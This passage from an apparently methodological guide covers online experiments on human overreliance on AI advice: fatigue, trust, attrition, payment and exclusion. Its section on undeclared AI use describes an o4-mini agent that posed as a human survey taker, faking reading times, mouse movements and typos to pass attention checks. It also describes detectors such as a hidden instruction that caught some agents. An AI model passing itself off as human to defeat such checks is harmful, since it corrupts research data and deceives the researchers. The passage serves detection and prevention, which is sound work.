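| 40 | 200 | 1.7 points |
| 60 | 143 | 1.9 points |

The differences are small, so researchers are largely free to choose the length for other reasons. Longer sessions are more worthwhile when each person works both with and without the AI, because skill then cancels out and σ_b becomes the variation in how much the AI helps different people. If σ_b is 5 points, the best number is about 57 biographies, and if it is 10 points, about 28.

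The experiment can include many different biographies without a longer session, because the software can draw each person's set from a larger pool.

All these calculations assume that the last trial measures the same thing as the first. If people stop checking the AI's suggestions halfway through, extra trials make the estimate more precise, but it is an average of two different behaviours.

### Fifty biographies in one session or in ten

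Experiments that find overreliance often give people 20 to 50 tasks in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that these long series were making people careless. Their participants read 50 biographies and picked each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction shown above the text. Some participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted in colour the words that had influenced the model.

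The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five and put exactly one wrong prediction in each block, so they could measure overreliance ten times over the series. They randomised the order of the blocks and of the biographies within them. One group did all the blocks in a single session, while the other did one block at a time and received a WhatsApp link to the next after at least an hour. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and the research platform SurveyCircle. After exclusions, 47 remained, or about 12 for each combination of session type and explanation.

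People relied on the AI more and worked faster as the series went on. The last column gives the fitted values from start to finish for people who did a single session without explanations:

| Outcome | Coefficient | Standard error | *p* | Start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | +0.0147 per block | 0.005 | 0.001 | 47% to 60% |
| Agreement | +0.0022 per biography | 0.001 | 0.006 | 72% to 82% |
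| Time per biography | −0.28 seconds per biography | 0.09 | 0.002 | 24 to 10 seconds |

Splitting the session did not clearly help. Overreliance started about 11 points higher in split sessions (coefficient +0.1078, standard error 0.031). In split sessions without explanations, it then fell slightly over the series, because an interaction of −0.0194 per block (standard error 0.007) outweighed the general rise. With explanations, it rose in both session types. Agreement was about the same in both (+0.0094, *p* = 0.56). People in split sessions took 27.5 seconds longer per biography at the start, perhaps because they were reading on phones, and they also sped up more.

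The *p*-values for overreliance are probably too small, because the regression used each group's average in each block and ignored differences between individuals. When Zhang and colleagues compared each person's overall overreliance instead, the difference between session types was not significant (*p* = 0.21). The rise in overreliance over the series is also less certain than it looks. About 35 people each gave one yes-or-no answer per block, and chance variation in those answers alone would give a standard error of about 0.008, not 0.005. The rise in agreement is more certain, because every biography contributes to it.

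These participants probably became more accurate even though they accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions. The coefficients imply that the share of correct predictions they followed also rose by about 10 percentage points. Because four fifths of the predictions were correct, this would outweigh the extra overreliance and raise accuracy by roughly 5 points overall. A researcher who measured only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the increase in overreliance.

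Tiredness could explain the faster answers and greater agreement, but so could growing trust in the AI, which would make people see less need to check it. The split sessions were meant to distinguish these explanations, since shorter sessions should have prevented the rise if tiredness caused it but not if trust did. But participants complained about the large number of sessions, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that splitting the work made it less tiring. Also, with 47 people, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in overreliance between the two session types only if it was at least about 20 points.

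If fatigue causes the rise, long panel studies exaggerate overreliance among people who use an AI a few times a day, but if trust causes it, it could happen to anyone who uses the AI for long enough.

### Larger experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later, larger experiments have had mixed results on whether reliance grows. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 Prolific participants answered nine questions about news videos in three rounds, and about two thirds of them could also ask a chatbot. From the first round to the third, the share of answers that participants took from the chatbot without watching the relevant part of the video rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Participants also got faster, and they were more accurate in the second and third rounds than in the first.

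This is consistent with the rise in agreement that Zhang and colleagues found, but it provides little evidence about overreliance. The chatbot gave deliberately wrong answers only in the third round, and only to one group, so there is no earlier measurement to compare with. In the first two rounds its answers were generally right, so using it more was a sensible way to save time. With only three rounds, fatigue is also a less likely explanation than growing trust or the discovery of a shortcut.

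Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, found no such trend among 216 Prolific participants. Each judged 20 medical cases and 20 football matches in about 27 minutes, without outcome feedback. Participants answered first, saw the AI's advice only if it disagreed with their answer, and switched to that advice 45% of the time. The coefficient for round number was −0.003 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.004. Over 40 cases, this is consistent with anything from a fall in switching of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so a rise as large as the one in the biography series is unlikely in this study.

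The difference may come from whether people answer before or after seeing the advice. Copying the advice saves little effort if people must first answer every case themselves, but it saves a lot if they see the prediction at once or can ask a chatbot instead of watching a video. Kornowicz and Thommes also counted switches to right and wrong advice together, so their coefficient might not show a change in overreliance alone.

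Trust can fall during a session when the AI is often wrong and participants get feedback. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 nurses and physicians each saw one of two fixed series of 21 cases. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases, and participants learned after each case whether it had been right. In one series, trust fell by 0.056 points per case on a 7-point scale, or about 1.1 points over the whole series. In the other, it barely changed (0.004 points per case). Everyone in a series saw the same cases in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the effect of position from the effects of particular cases and errors. The series without a decline also had a 45-second limit per case.

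An average trend can also hide individual changes in opposite directions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites earlier work in which a mixture of distinct decision strategies described a group's behaviour better than a single average process did. If half of the participants come to trust the AI and the other half lose trust in it, the group's average trend is flat. A random slope for position in the regression shows how much the trend varies between people.

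### How changes cancel in an average

Suppose that in the first half of an AI block people follow 90% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones. In the second half they check less and follow 95% and 60%. The AI is right on 80% of cases and there are two possible answers, so accuracy is:

- First half: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%
- Second half: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

Overreliance has risen by 20 points, but accuracy has not changed, so a check for order effects based on accuracy alone would miss the rise.

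Baker and colleagues give an example of cancellation from a gambling task in which 504 people each drew 100 cards from good and bad decks. People preferred the bad decks for about the first 20 draws and the good ones in the last 40. Over all 100 draws they chose good decks 54% of the time, which looks like a slight preference held throughout. When the researchers added trials in the order people had done them, the power to detect any preference was high after 40 trials, fell almost to zero at around 60 and then rose again.

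A comparison of averages can also miss a trend because it is too imprecise. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 81 people played three negotiation games with different kinds of AI help. Their scores averaged 0.556 in the first game they played, 0.557 in the second and 0.611 in the third. The paper reports no significant learning or fatigue. But if a person's scores in different games are unrelated, the 95% interval for the gain from the first game to the third runs from about −0.01 to +0.12, which includes an improvement of a fifth over the first game's average.

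The typical pattern of early gains and later losses is easiest to see in a simple task with many participants. In *Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds* (Bönstrup, Iturrate and colleagues, 2020), 389 Mechanical Turk workers typed a five-key sequence as fast as they could with their left hand. They did 36 rounds, each with ten seconds of typing and ten seconds of rest. Their speed rose by 1.93 keypresses per second over the 12 minutes, and 1.31 of that came in the first five rounds. By round 12, after four minutes, they had made 95% of their total gain. From round 6 onwards, they slowed down within each ten seconds of typing, although they stayed far faster than at the start.

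Early on, almost all of the improvement appeared during the ten-second rests between bursts of typing. These gains were about as large when the bursts were halved to five seconds, which suggests that they were not just recovery from tired fingers. Typing a sequence is a different kind of task from judging a biography, so neither the four minutes nor the benefit of ten-second rests carries over to decision support. The useful lesson is that people can still perform well above their starting level after fatigue has begun.

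### Telling learning, fatigue and trust apart

The three explanations predict different results late in a session:

| Late in the session | Better at the task | Tired | More trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Falls | Often falls | Falls |
| Wrong suggestions followed | Fewer | More | More |
| Accuracy on cases without AI | Rises | Falls | No change |
| After a break | No change | Partly recovers | No change |

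Spreading the AI's errors evenly across blocks lets researchers measure overreliance at each stage of the session. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), people read 24 chest X-rays in three blocks of eight, with two wrong AI recommendations in each block. One error per block is enough to estimate a group's average overreliance, but only with many participants. With ten such blocks, a study of 200 participants has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance of about 9 percentage points from the first block to the last. With 47 participants, the rise would have to be about 18 points for the same chance of detection.

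**Response times** are easy to record but ambiguous on their own. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two posts moderators should review first. They took 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth, which the paper attributes to growing familiarity. Much of the drop came after a single trial, too early for fatigue. A later drop in time, together with more acceptance of wrong suggestions, is better evidence that people are checking less, though it does not show why.

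Researchers can separate the effects of fatigue from those of trust in the AI by having participants do a few cases without the AI near the start and end of the session, or by having one group work without it throughout. Fatigue should worsen performance on these cases too, but trust in the AI should not affect it. Practice can hide the decline from fatigue, so it helps to include some cases that are easy from the start, where participants have little to learn.

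**Repeated cases.** Showing the same case early and late in a session removes differences in case difficulty. If people increasingly contradict their earlier answers, they may be guessing. But they may remember a case, especially a biography, so repetition works better with images that look alike. *The double-pass correlation* suggests that about 31 repeated trials may be needed to measure one adult's consistency, which is too many for most panel sessions. A few repeats per person can still give a group average. Each repeated case should appear under the same condition both times, unlike in *Interacting with fallible AI*, where participants classified the same images first alone and then with AI advice.

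Researchers can test most directly whether 60 trials give a different answer from 20 by randomly assigning people to one or the other. They can tell each group at the start how long its session will be, then compare the AI's effect between the groups. They can also compare the first 20 trials, where any difference comes from people pacing themselves for a longer session. Evidence without random assignment is weaker. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations* describes a study in which researchers lengthened short attention tests after a pilot. In the main study, fewer people completed the tests, more responded carelessly, and errors rose on a test that was otherwise unchanged. The longer tests are a likely cause, but the pilot and the main study also had different participants.

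### Breaks and split sessions

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that long-term crowd workers kept a constant accuracy and became faster, and suggested that they may stop or take a break when tired. Participants in an experiment usually have less freedom to do this, because those who leave early may not be paid. Some will therefore stay but put in less effort, which they can easily do by copying the AI.

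A short optional break restores some of this freedom. In the biography experiment, it fits best between the two blocks, where it interrupts neither condition. If blocks are long enough to need a break in the middle, every block should have one at the same point. A break only before the AI block would make the AI look better, because people would be fresher when they used it. The software should record how long each break lasts.

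Researchers can test whether fatigue explains rising reliance by giving a random half of participants a break partway through the AI block. If overreliance drops after the break, fatigue is a likely cause. If it continues to rise at the same rate, growing trust becomes more plausible, although the break may have been too short to relieve fatigue.

Splitting the work over several days gives people more rest but adds reminders, repeated logins and chances to drop out. The ten-session design shows that people may also find it more annoying than one long session. Two or three sessions seem a better compromise than ten. For 40 biographies in 25 minutes, a single session with one break is probably enough.

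### Setting the length with a pilot

Van der Linde (2026), in *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research*, describes a ten-person pilot that led to changes in the main study, which was to test how equipment and game settings affect players of the shooting game Counter-Strike. In the pilot, participants played six ten-minute rounds in a row under each condition. They reported pronounced fatigue, and their performance declined over the rounds. They also scored more kills with the settings they tried later, a sign of learning. Van der Linde halved the rounds per condition to three and put at least seven days between sessions.

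The main study then followed 170 players for 18 weeks. Players' performance in the first weekly session with a group of settings did not differ from that in the next two on any of five measures. This suggests that performance changed little from one week to the next, but slow improvement over 18 weeks could be too small to see within three. A few effects on kills and deaths also lost significance when order was added to the analysis.

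An experiment on AI advice can follow a similar procedure:

1. **Run 20 to 30 people through the longest version under consideration.** The order of cases should be different for each person, so that hard cases do not collect at one end. A one-question rating of tiredness after each block shows when people begin to flag. Tsuchiya and Baba asked about cognitive load only after all 50 predictions, which cannot show when it rose.

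2. **Plot the results by position.** Time, accuracy on easy cases, and acceptance of right and wrong suggestions each need their own line. With 30 people and ten blocks, the pilot can reliably detect only a rise of about 23 points in overreliance. A flat line is therefore no proof that reliance is stable, and the main analysis should include position whatever the pilot finds.

3. **Estimate the two spreads.** Baker and colleagues average the variation within each person to get σ_w, then calculate σ_b as √(σ_s² − σ_w²/*k*), where σ_s is the standard deviation of people's scores. If scores on 40 biographies have a standard deviation of 12.3 points and σ_w is 45, σ_b is 10.

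4. **Choose the shortest session that answers the question.** It needs enough AI errors to measure overreliance and should end before accuracy on easy cases falls. *Measuring individual differences in the speed of attention* used existing data to find out how few trials and people would have been enough, by drawing smaller and smaller samples from them. For session length, researchers should keep the first 20 or 30 trials in order, because a random selection would mix early and late behaviour. If the question is about experienced users, the early trials may have to serve as practice, which makes the session longer.

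5. **Place the breaks and test the final version on a few new people.** A shorter session can change how people pace themselves from the first trial, so cutting the pilot data at trial 30 does not show exactly how a 30-trial session would go.

6. **State the expected time truthfully.** The listing should give the median time from the final version, including instructions, practice, breaks and the questionnaire. If half of the pilot participants need more than 25 minutes, advertising 15 will leave many people rushing through the last block, and their haste will look like growing trust in the AI.

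## Recruiting, paying and screening panel participants

The researchers decide who is eligible for the biography study on Prolific, but they never see who takes part. A participant may be half watching television, have done a similar study last week, ask a chatbot for the answers or leave after ten minutes. In an experiment on AI advice, these problems can bias the result as well as add noise, because people with an AI's help have different reasons to cheat or quit than people without it.

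### Inattention and attention checks

Suppose the AI's suggestions raise attentive participants' accuracy from 60% to 72%, a benefit of 12 points, and one participant in ten pays no attention. If the inattentive participants click at random throughout, they score about 50% with and without the AI, and the measured benefit falls to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points. But they may instead copy the AI's suggestions, which is as quick as clicking at random. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they then score 50% without it and 80% with it, and the measured benefit rises to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 13.8 points. Participants who copy answer very quickly, perform at chance without the AI and agree with it almost every time.

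Researchers usually look for inattention with attention checks, such as an item that tells participants to choose a particular answer whatever they think. Attentive people sometimes fail these too, since people can have a momentary lapse even when trying hard, as the psychologist Justin Sulik points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. If an attentive person misses 5% of checks, excluding everyone who fails any of three checks removes 14% of attentive people. Excluding only those who fail at least two removes under 1% of attentive people and still catches 84% of people who pick at random among four options.

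The choice of panel also affects data quality and cost. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people from 10 platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Panels that recruit and manage their own members gave better data than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' members, and they were the cheapest once the researchers applied quality thresholds. Prolific, which recruits and manages its own panel, funded the study and employs two of its authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

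Some poor data comes from people who cannot read the materials well. A team led by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the rival panel company CloudResearch, showed pictures of everyday objects to Mechanical Turk (MTurk) workers with a record of poor answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 96% of them used Indian-English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, and the team concluded that these workers were probably in India. Someone who struggles with English would do badly on biographies without the AI and gain a lot from copying it, which would again inflate the measured benefit.

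### People who have done it before

MTurk's pool of participants is small and potentially overused, as Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) note in *Online panels in social science research*. A person who has already taken a study like the biography experiment is practiced, knows the quiz questions, and may remember from the debriefing that some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Such people tend to start fast and accurate and then improve little. If a fifth of the sample no longer improves, an average practice gain of 4 points among the rest would appear as 3.2 points across the whole sample.

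Random assignment spreads repeat participants across conditions, so they do not by themselves bias the comparison. But they make the sample more practised and more suspicious of the AI than new users would be. Researchers can block accounts that took part in their pilots or earlier versions of the study, and ask participants at the end whether they have seen a similar task elsewhere.

One person may also hold several accounts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and found that 41% of participants on MTurk had closely related IP addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Related addresses can have an innocent explanation, but someone with two accounts could end up in both groups of a between-participants experiment.

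### When the unaided group has an AI too

Undeclared AI use is especially harmful here because it gives the unaided group the help that the experiment withholds. If 30% of that group secretly get the full 12-point benefit, the group averages 60 + 0.3 × 12 = 63.6%. The aided group still averages 72%, so the measured benefit is only 8.4 points. More generally, the measured benefit is the true benefit multiplied by the share of the unaided group who don't cheat. A larger sample doesn't correct this, and neither does counterbalancing, because people can open a chatbot in whichever block lacks the AI.

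The error is larger if the chatbot is more accurate than the experiment's AI, which is wrong on 20% of biographies by design. If a chatbot is right on 95% of them and 30% of the unaided group copy its answers, that group averages 70.5% and the measured benefit shrinks to 1.5 points. If 30% of the aided group copy its answers as well, the measured benefit rises to 8.4 points. But the aided participants who copy the chatbot reject nearly all of the planted errors, so the study understates overreliance.

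Evidence is mixed on how much participants gain by secretly using chatbots. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that participants whose typing did not match their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In Xu and Malkin's survey, fewer of the people who seemed to have used a chatbot for their written answers got a multiple-choice comprehension question right (67% against 91%), perhaps because they clicked through it without help. However, 41 of the 46 suspected chatbot users came from MTurk, so the gap may reflect the platform more than chatbot use.

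### How common undeclared AI is

Much of the current debate began with an AI agent that takes surveys by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a prompt of about 500 words and software to operate the survey page. For each survey, the agent received an age, education and income, and it kept track of its earlier answers. It simulated reading times and mouse movements, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It could also work out what the researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly.

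Westwood showed what an agent can do on a survey when someone gives it the link. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that operating unnoticed on a panel is different, because the agent also needs an account with a credible history and has to avoid detection across many studies. They distinguish both kinds of agent from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. Separating agents from assisted people is still useful, because the evidence on the two differs greatly.

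Xu and Malkin looked for assisted people by logging copying and pasting and by asking participants directly. Gordon and colleagues looked for agents with a detector built by Prolific. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also looked for agents, using tests that agents usually failed and that people the team had verified as human usually passed. CloudResearch has also published a figure from its own monitoring, in Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived*.

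| Source | What it counts | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of chatbot use in written answers | Prolific 8%, MTurk 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Text pasted or typed with too few keystrokes | Prolific about 9% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Automated participants | MTurk 11–16%, other platforms 1% or less |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failed tests for AI | Prolific 6%, CloudResearch 10%, MTurk 40% |
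| Robinson | Autonomous agents | CloudResearch under 0.1% of traffic |

All five studies estimated undeclared AI use on the better panels at 10% or less, and the three that tested MTurk found far more there. Xu and Malkin's 8% is 4 people out of 50, so the 95% interval is about 3% to 19%, but the keystroke study found nearly the same share among 928 people. The rate can be much higher in individual studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that its authors' own lab saw signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions.

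The two studies of agents seem to disagree about how common agents are on the better panels. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also tested people in person, and 2.4% of those people failed. Allowing for that rate of false alarms lowers the shares to about 4% for Prolific, 8% for CloudResearch and 39% for MTurk. But people are probably more careful under supervision than at home, so some of the remaining failures may come from humans who were careless or used a chatbot. The share of agents alone could therefore be much closer to the 1% that Gordon and colleagues found. Even the participants they flagged on MTurk gave inconsistent answers and showed poor comprehension, more like scripted bots than language models.

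Undeclared AI use would reduce a 12-point benefit to about 11 points at a rate of 9%, and to about 2 points at 84%. These rates come from written answers, and nobody has yet shown how often people consult a chatbot when choosing between two options. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* gives the highest risk rating to text-heavy tasks, which would include the biographies.

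AI agents can complete click-based tasks. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected from unusual response times that bots had taken one of their experiments on Prolific. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared their data with a similar experiment run offline and showed that such response times don't prove that bots took part. The original team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), but presented videos of bots they had created by prompting alone completing three typical behavioural tasks.

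All of these figures come from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the cost of running agents has fallen. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on a single desktop computer, paying only for electricity. Commercial models cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Running an agent on a study that pays $5 would therefore be profitable, and the main remaining obstacle is getting past the panel's account checks.

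### What detection catches

Prolific's detector recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%, but that would only make AI agents look more common than they are. The detector may also miss some agents, which is a more serious worry because the 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, one of them built by Prolific. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

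Rilla and colleagues tested checks that any researcher can add. Nine agents each completed a survey 40 times, and no check caught all of them. Three of the checks did catch certain agents on every run:

- An instruction hidden in a part of the page that people cannot see caught five agents.
- Logging attempts to paste text caught two.
- Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a session looks, caught the other two.

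Together, these three would have caught all 360 runs. But the result may not last, because the five agents that obeyed the hidden instruction all used the same browser extension, and nobody had tuned any of the nine agents to evade the checks. The agents differed from 3,242 people on Prolific far more in their written answers than in their timing or ratings. A study that collects only clicks can't use this difference, so it is worth asking participants to write a sentence or two, for example about which clues they used to spot a professor.

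Someone who photographs the screen and asks a chatbot on a phone would pass all three checks. Switching to another browser tab is weak evidence of chatbot use, since Xu and Malkin found that it missed many suspected users and wrongly flagged many others. A better sign is accuracy that people cannot reach by themselves. If a pilot shows that unaided people do no better than chance on ten very hard biographies, only about 1% of participants would get nine or more right by luck. A well-prompted agent could still fake mistakes, as Westwood's did when it posed as someone with little schooling and named only 30% of US state capitals correctly.

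Prevention costs less than detection. Both MTurk and Prolific already forbid AI use, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, but a direct request may still help. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to agree to work without AI, suspected use fell from 4 in 50 to none in 50. That difference could easily be chance, and other researchers still found up to 24% of crowd workers using a language model after such a request. The request also deterred some commercial agents. Anthropic's Claude refused the survey in all 30 attempts once it included the request, and Perplexity completed it in only 7 of 30. (Google's Gemini refused even without it.)

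Blocking copy and paste worked less well. At least 27% of MTurk participants still appeared to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

### When more people leave one condition

Judging 40 biographies without AI suggestions is harder than judging them with suggestions, so more people may drop out of the unaided group. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, half with a true accuracy of 50% and half with 70%, and the AI has no effect on accuracy.

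| | Unaided group | Aided group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 weak, 50 strong | 50 weak, 50 strong |
| Leave | 30 weak | 5 weak |
| Finish | 20 weak, 50 strong | 45 weak, 50 strong |
| Average of those who finish | 64.3% | 60.5% |

The AI seems to lower accuracy by 3.8 points, although it changed nobody's answers. If the weaker participants had left the aided group instead, the AI would have seemed to help. Equal dropout can also bias the comparison. If 15 weak participants leave the unaided group and 15 strong participants leave the aided group, the AI again seems to lower accuracy, this time by 3.5 points.

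Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that 30% to 50% of participants left some ordinary psychology experiments on MTurk, and that the rate varied between conditions. To show the danger, they asked people to imagine applying either eyeliner or aftershave. Those who finished the eyeliner version weighed about 23 pounds less, as Collins reports in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*. Women made up 43% of the finishers in that version and 30% in the other, because different people had quit. (That gap alone would explain only about 4 pounds, so the rest must come from chance or from other differences between those who stayed.)

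Another of their experiments gave a plausible but false result. They asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and then asked again. Nobody dropped out of the group that wrote nothing, but 36% of the group that had to explain did, and most of them opposed gun control. So the remaining answers suggested that explaining their views makes people favour stricter laws.

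Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by telling people why quitting midway harms research and having them type a sentence promising to answer the open-ended questions. In the biography study, researchers could tell everyone before random assignment that they may have to judge all 40 cases without help, and ask them to agree to that. People who dislike the prospect then leave before they are in either group, so the comparison stays fair, although it describes only people willing to do the work. The software should assign the condition as late as possible, after the instructions and any practice that both groups share.

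Researchers should report dropout by condition, by sequence and by the trial at which people left. Few do. Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, read all 131 experimental articles in a specialist journal and found that 60% never mentioned dropout. Of the 33 that reported some dropout, only three clearly analysed and accounted for it. Their free software plots dropout at each question for each condition.

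Scores collected before random assignment help show who dropped out. If everyone first judges ten biographies alone, the finishers in the unaided group should have higher scores on those ten. Adding this score to the regression corrects part of the bias, but more than two thirds would remain because ten trials measure skill only roughly.

### Bounds on what dropout could hide

When many people have left, researchers can calculate extreme-value bounds, the lowest and highest effects that fit the data, by filling in the missing scores with the worst and best possible values. In the example, the unaided finishers contribute 0.7 × 64.3 = 45 points to their group's average, and the 30 missing people could add 0 to 30 points, so the average lies between 45% and 75%. The same calculation gives 57.5% to 62.5% for the aided group. The effect therefore lies between 57.5 − 75 = −17.5 and 62.5 − 45 =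 +17.5 points.

This range rests on almost no assumptions and is usually too wide to be useful. Few people's true accuracy on a two-way choice is below 50% or above 90%, and using those limits narrows the range considerably.

A third method, Lee bounds, assumes that the AI affects dropout in only one direction, so that anyone who would finish without the AI would also finish with it. The aided group then has 25 extra finishers who would have dropped out without it. Researchers can't tell which 25 they are, so they remove the group's 25 highest scorers and compare the remaining 70 with the unaided group, then repeat the comparison with the 25 lowest scorers removed instead.

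| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scores could be anything | −17.5 points | +17.5 points |
| Missing scores lie between 50% and 90% | −12 points | +2 points |
| The AI only makes people more likely to stay | −7.1 points | 0 points |

All three ranges include the true effect of zero, while the simple comparison of finishers suggests harm. The Lee bounds apply only to people who would finish in either condition. They would also be wider in practice, because real scores vary by chance and some of the 25 most extreme scores would be extreme only through luck. If only five people were missing from each group of 100, even the widest range would span just 10 points, so preventing dropout helps more than any correction afterwards.

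### What the payment rewards

Most studies of AI advice pay everyone the same base amount, and many add a bonus. Of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, 83 mentioned base pay, 52 a bonus and 47 both. Researchers rarely explained why they chose these amounts, and only 12 papers discussed how the payment might have affected the results.

With flat pay, a participant earns as much for copying every AI suggestion as for working carefully. A bonus for each correct answer can also reward copying. In the biography study, people who weigh the suggestions get 15 of 20 answers right, while someone who copies them all gets 16. At 5 cents per correct answer, the copier earns 5 cents more and finishes several minutes sooner. The bonus rewards copying whenever the AI alone does better than people working with it, which is the usual finding.

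A bonus for reaching an accuracy threshold can motivate participants with and without AI differently. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. An unaided participant who is right about 65% of the time would have a strong reason to try harder, while one whose AI is right on exactly 80% of cases could guarantee the bonus by copying its answers.

Some payment schemes deduct money for errors. One paid 5 cents for a right final answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, a difference of 7 cents per decision. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so such a scheme may motivate participants more than expected for its cost.

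*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared two payment schemes on MTurk. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong on about half of the reviews. One group expected a fixed payment, while the other could lose money from a promised bonus. Each error would take 80 cents from $2 on half of the reviews and 10 cents from $1 on the rest.

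Compared with people on fixed pay, those facing the larger losses more often switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and those facing the smaller losses more often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Final accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, so the threat of losing money changed how people used the advice without improving their decisions.

Even the change in reliance is uncertain. The paper reports an effect size of 0.023 and a *p*-value of 0.008 for its main result. An effect that small could not be significant with 85 people, so the test presumably treated each decision as an independent observation, or one of the numbers is wrong. The experiment also had no group with the same bonus framed as a gain, so it cannot separate the effect of fearing a loss from the effect of having a bonus.

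Paying for accuracy also rewards participants for secretly using a chatbot, especially in the unaided group, where people have more to gain from one. For most panel studies, it is reasonable to offer fair flat pay with a modest bonus per correct answer and to ask participants clearly not to use outside help. The terms should be the same in both conditions, and participants should learn them before they start. Researchers who think the payment is causing their result can randomly assign participants to two payment schemes, though this takes a much larger sample, as randomizing feedback does.

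### Exclusion rules that do not bias the comparison

Researchers who choose an exclusion rule after seeing the results can unintentionally pick the one that gives the clearest effect. The preregistration should therefore state which checks count, how many failures lead to exclusion, what response time is too fast, and what counts as evidence of a chatbot. Haduong and Smith recruited 161 people and analysed 85. When nearly half of a sample is dropped, the choice of rule can easily decide the outcome.

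An exclusion rule fixed in advance can still bias the comparison if it depends on behaviour that the condition can change. Suppose that, with suggestions on the screen, 20% of people stop reading the biographies and copy the AI, while the other 80% keep reading and accept a quarter of its errors. Overreliance in the aided group is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%. The people who stopped reading fail an attention check hidden in the text of a biography. Excluding them lowers the figure to 25%, which removes much of the overreliance the experiment was meant to measure. Similar people in the unaided group had to read the biographies, so they passed the check and stayed in.

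Haduong and Smith's attention check came after eight reviews, when participants already knew how they would be paid. A bonus may well have kept some people attentive who would otherwise have failed the check, in which case the two remaining groups were no longer comparable. Haduong and Smith also excluded people with several extremely long response times, although time spent on the advice was one of their outcomes.

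Excluding suspected chatbot users raises the same problem. In the earlier example, 30% of the unaided group cheated, and the measured benefit was 8.4 points instead of 12. If the cheaters are a random selection of the group, removing them restores the correct answer. But if they are all weak participants, like the people who dropped out, the 70 honest ones average 64.3% and the measured benefit falls to 72 − 64.3 = 7.7 points, which is even further from 12.

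Researchers can place an attention check, a request to work without AI and a few hard cases that reveal outside help before random assignment, along with the comprehension quiz and practice criteria. People who fail a check after assignment should stay in the main analysis. Researchers can report these failures by condition, as a separate outcome, and add a second analysis that excludes the people who failed. If the two analyses give different results, the bounds used for dropout also apply here, with the excluded people counted as missing.

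## What results from online participants say about other users

Suppose the biography researchers ran their experiment well and found that the AI's suggestions raised accuracy by 6 points. That estimate describes Prolific members who sorted biographies for $5, in 25 minutes, with help from a scripted AI. A firm deciding whether to give its recruiters a similar tool needs to know its effect on different people, who have more at stake, will use the tool for months and can probably hold a conversation with it. Any of these differences could change the effect, and a larger sample would not remove them.

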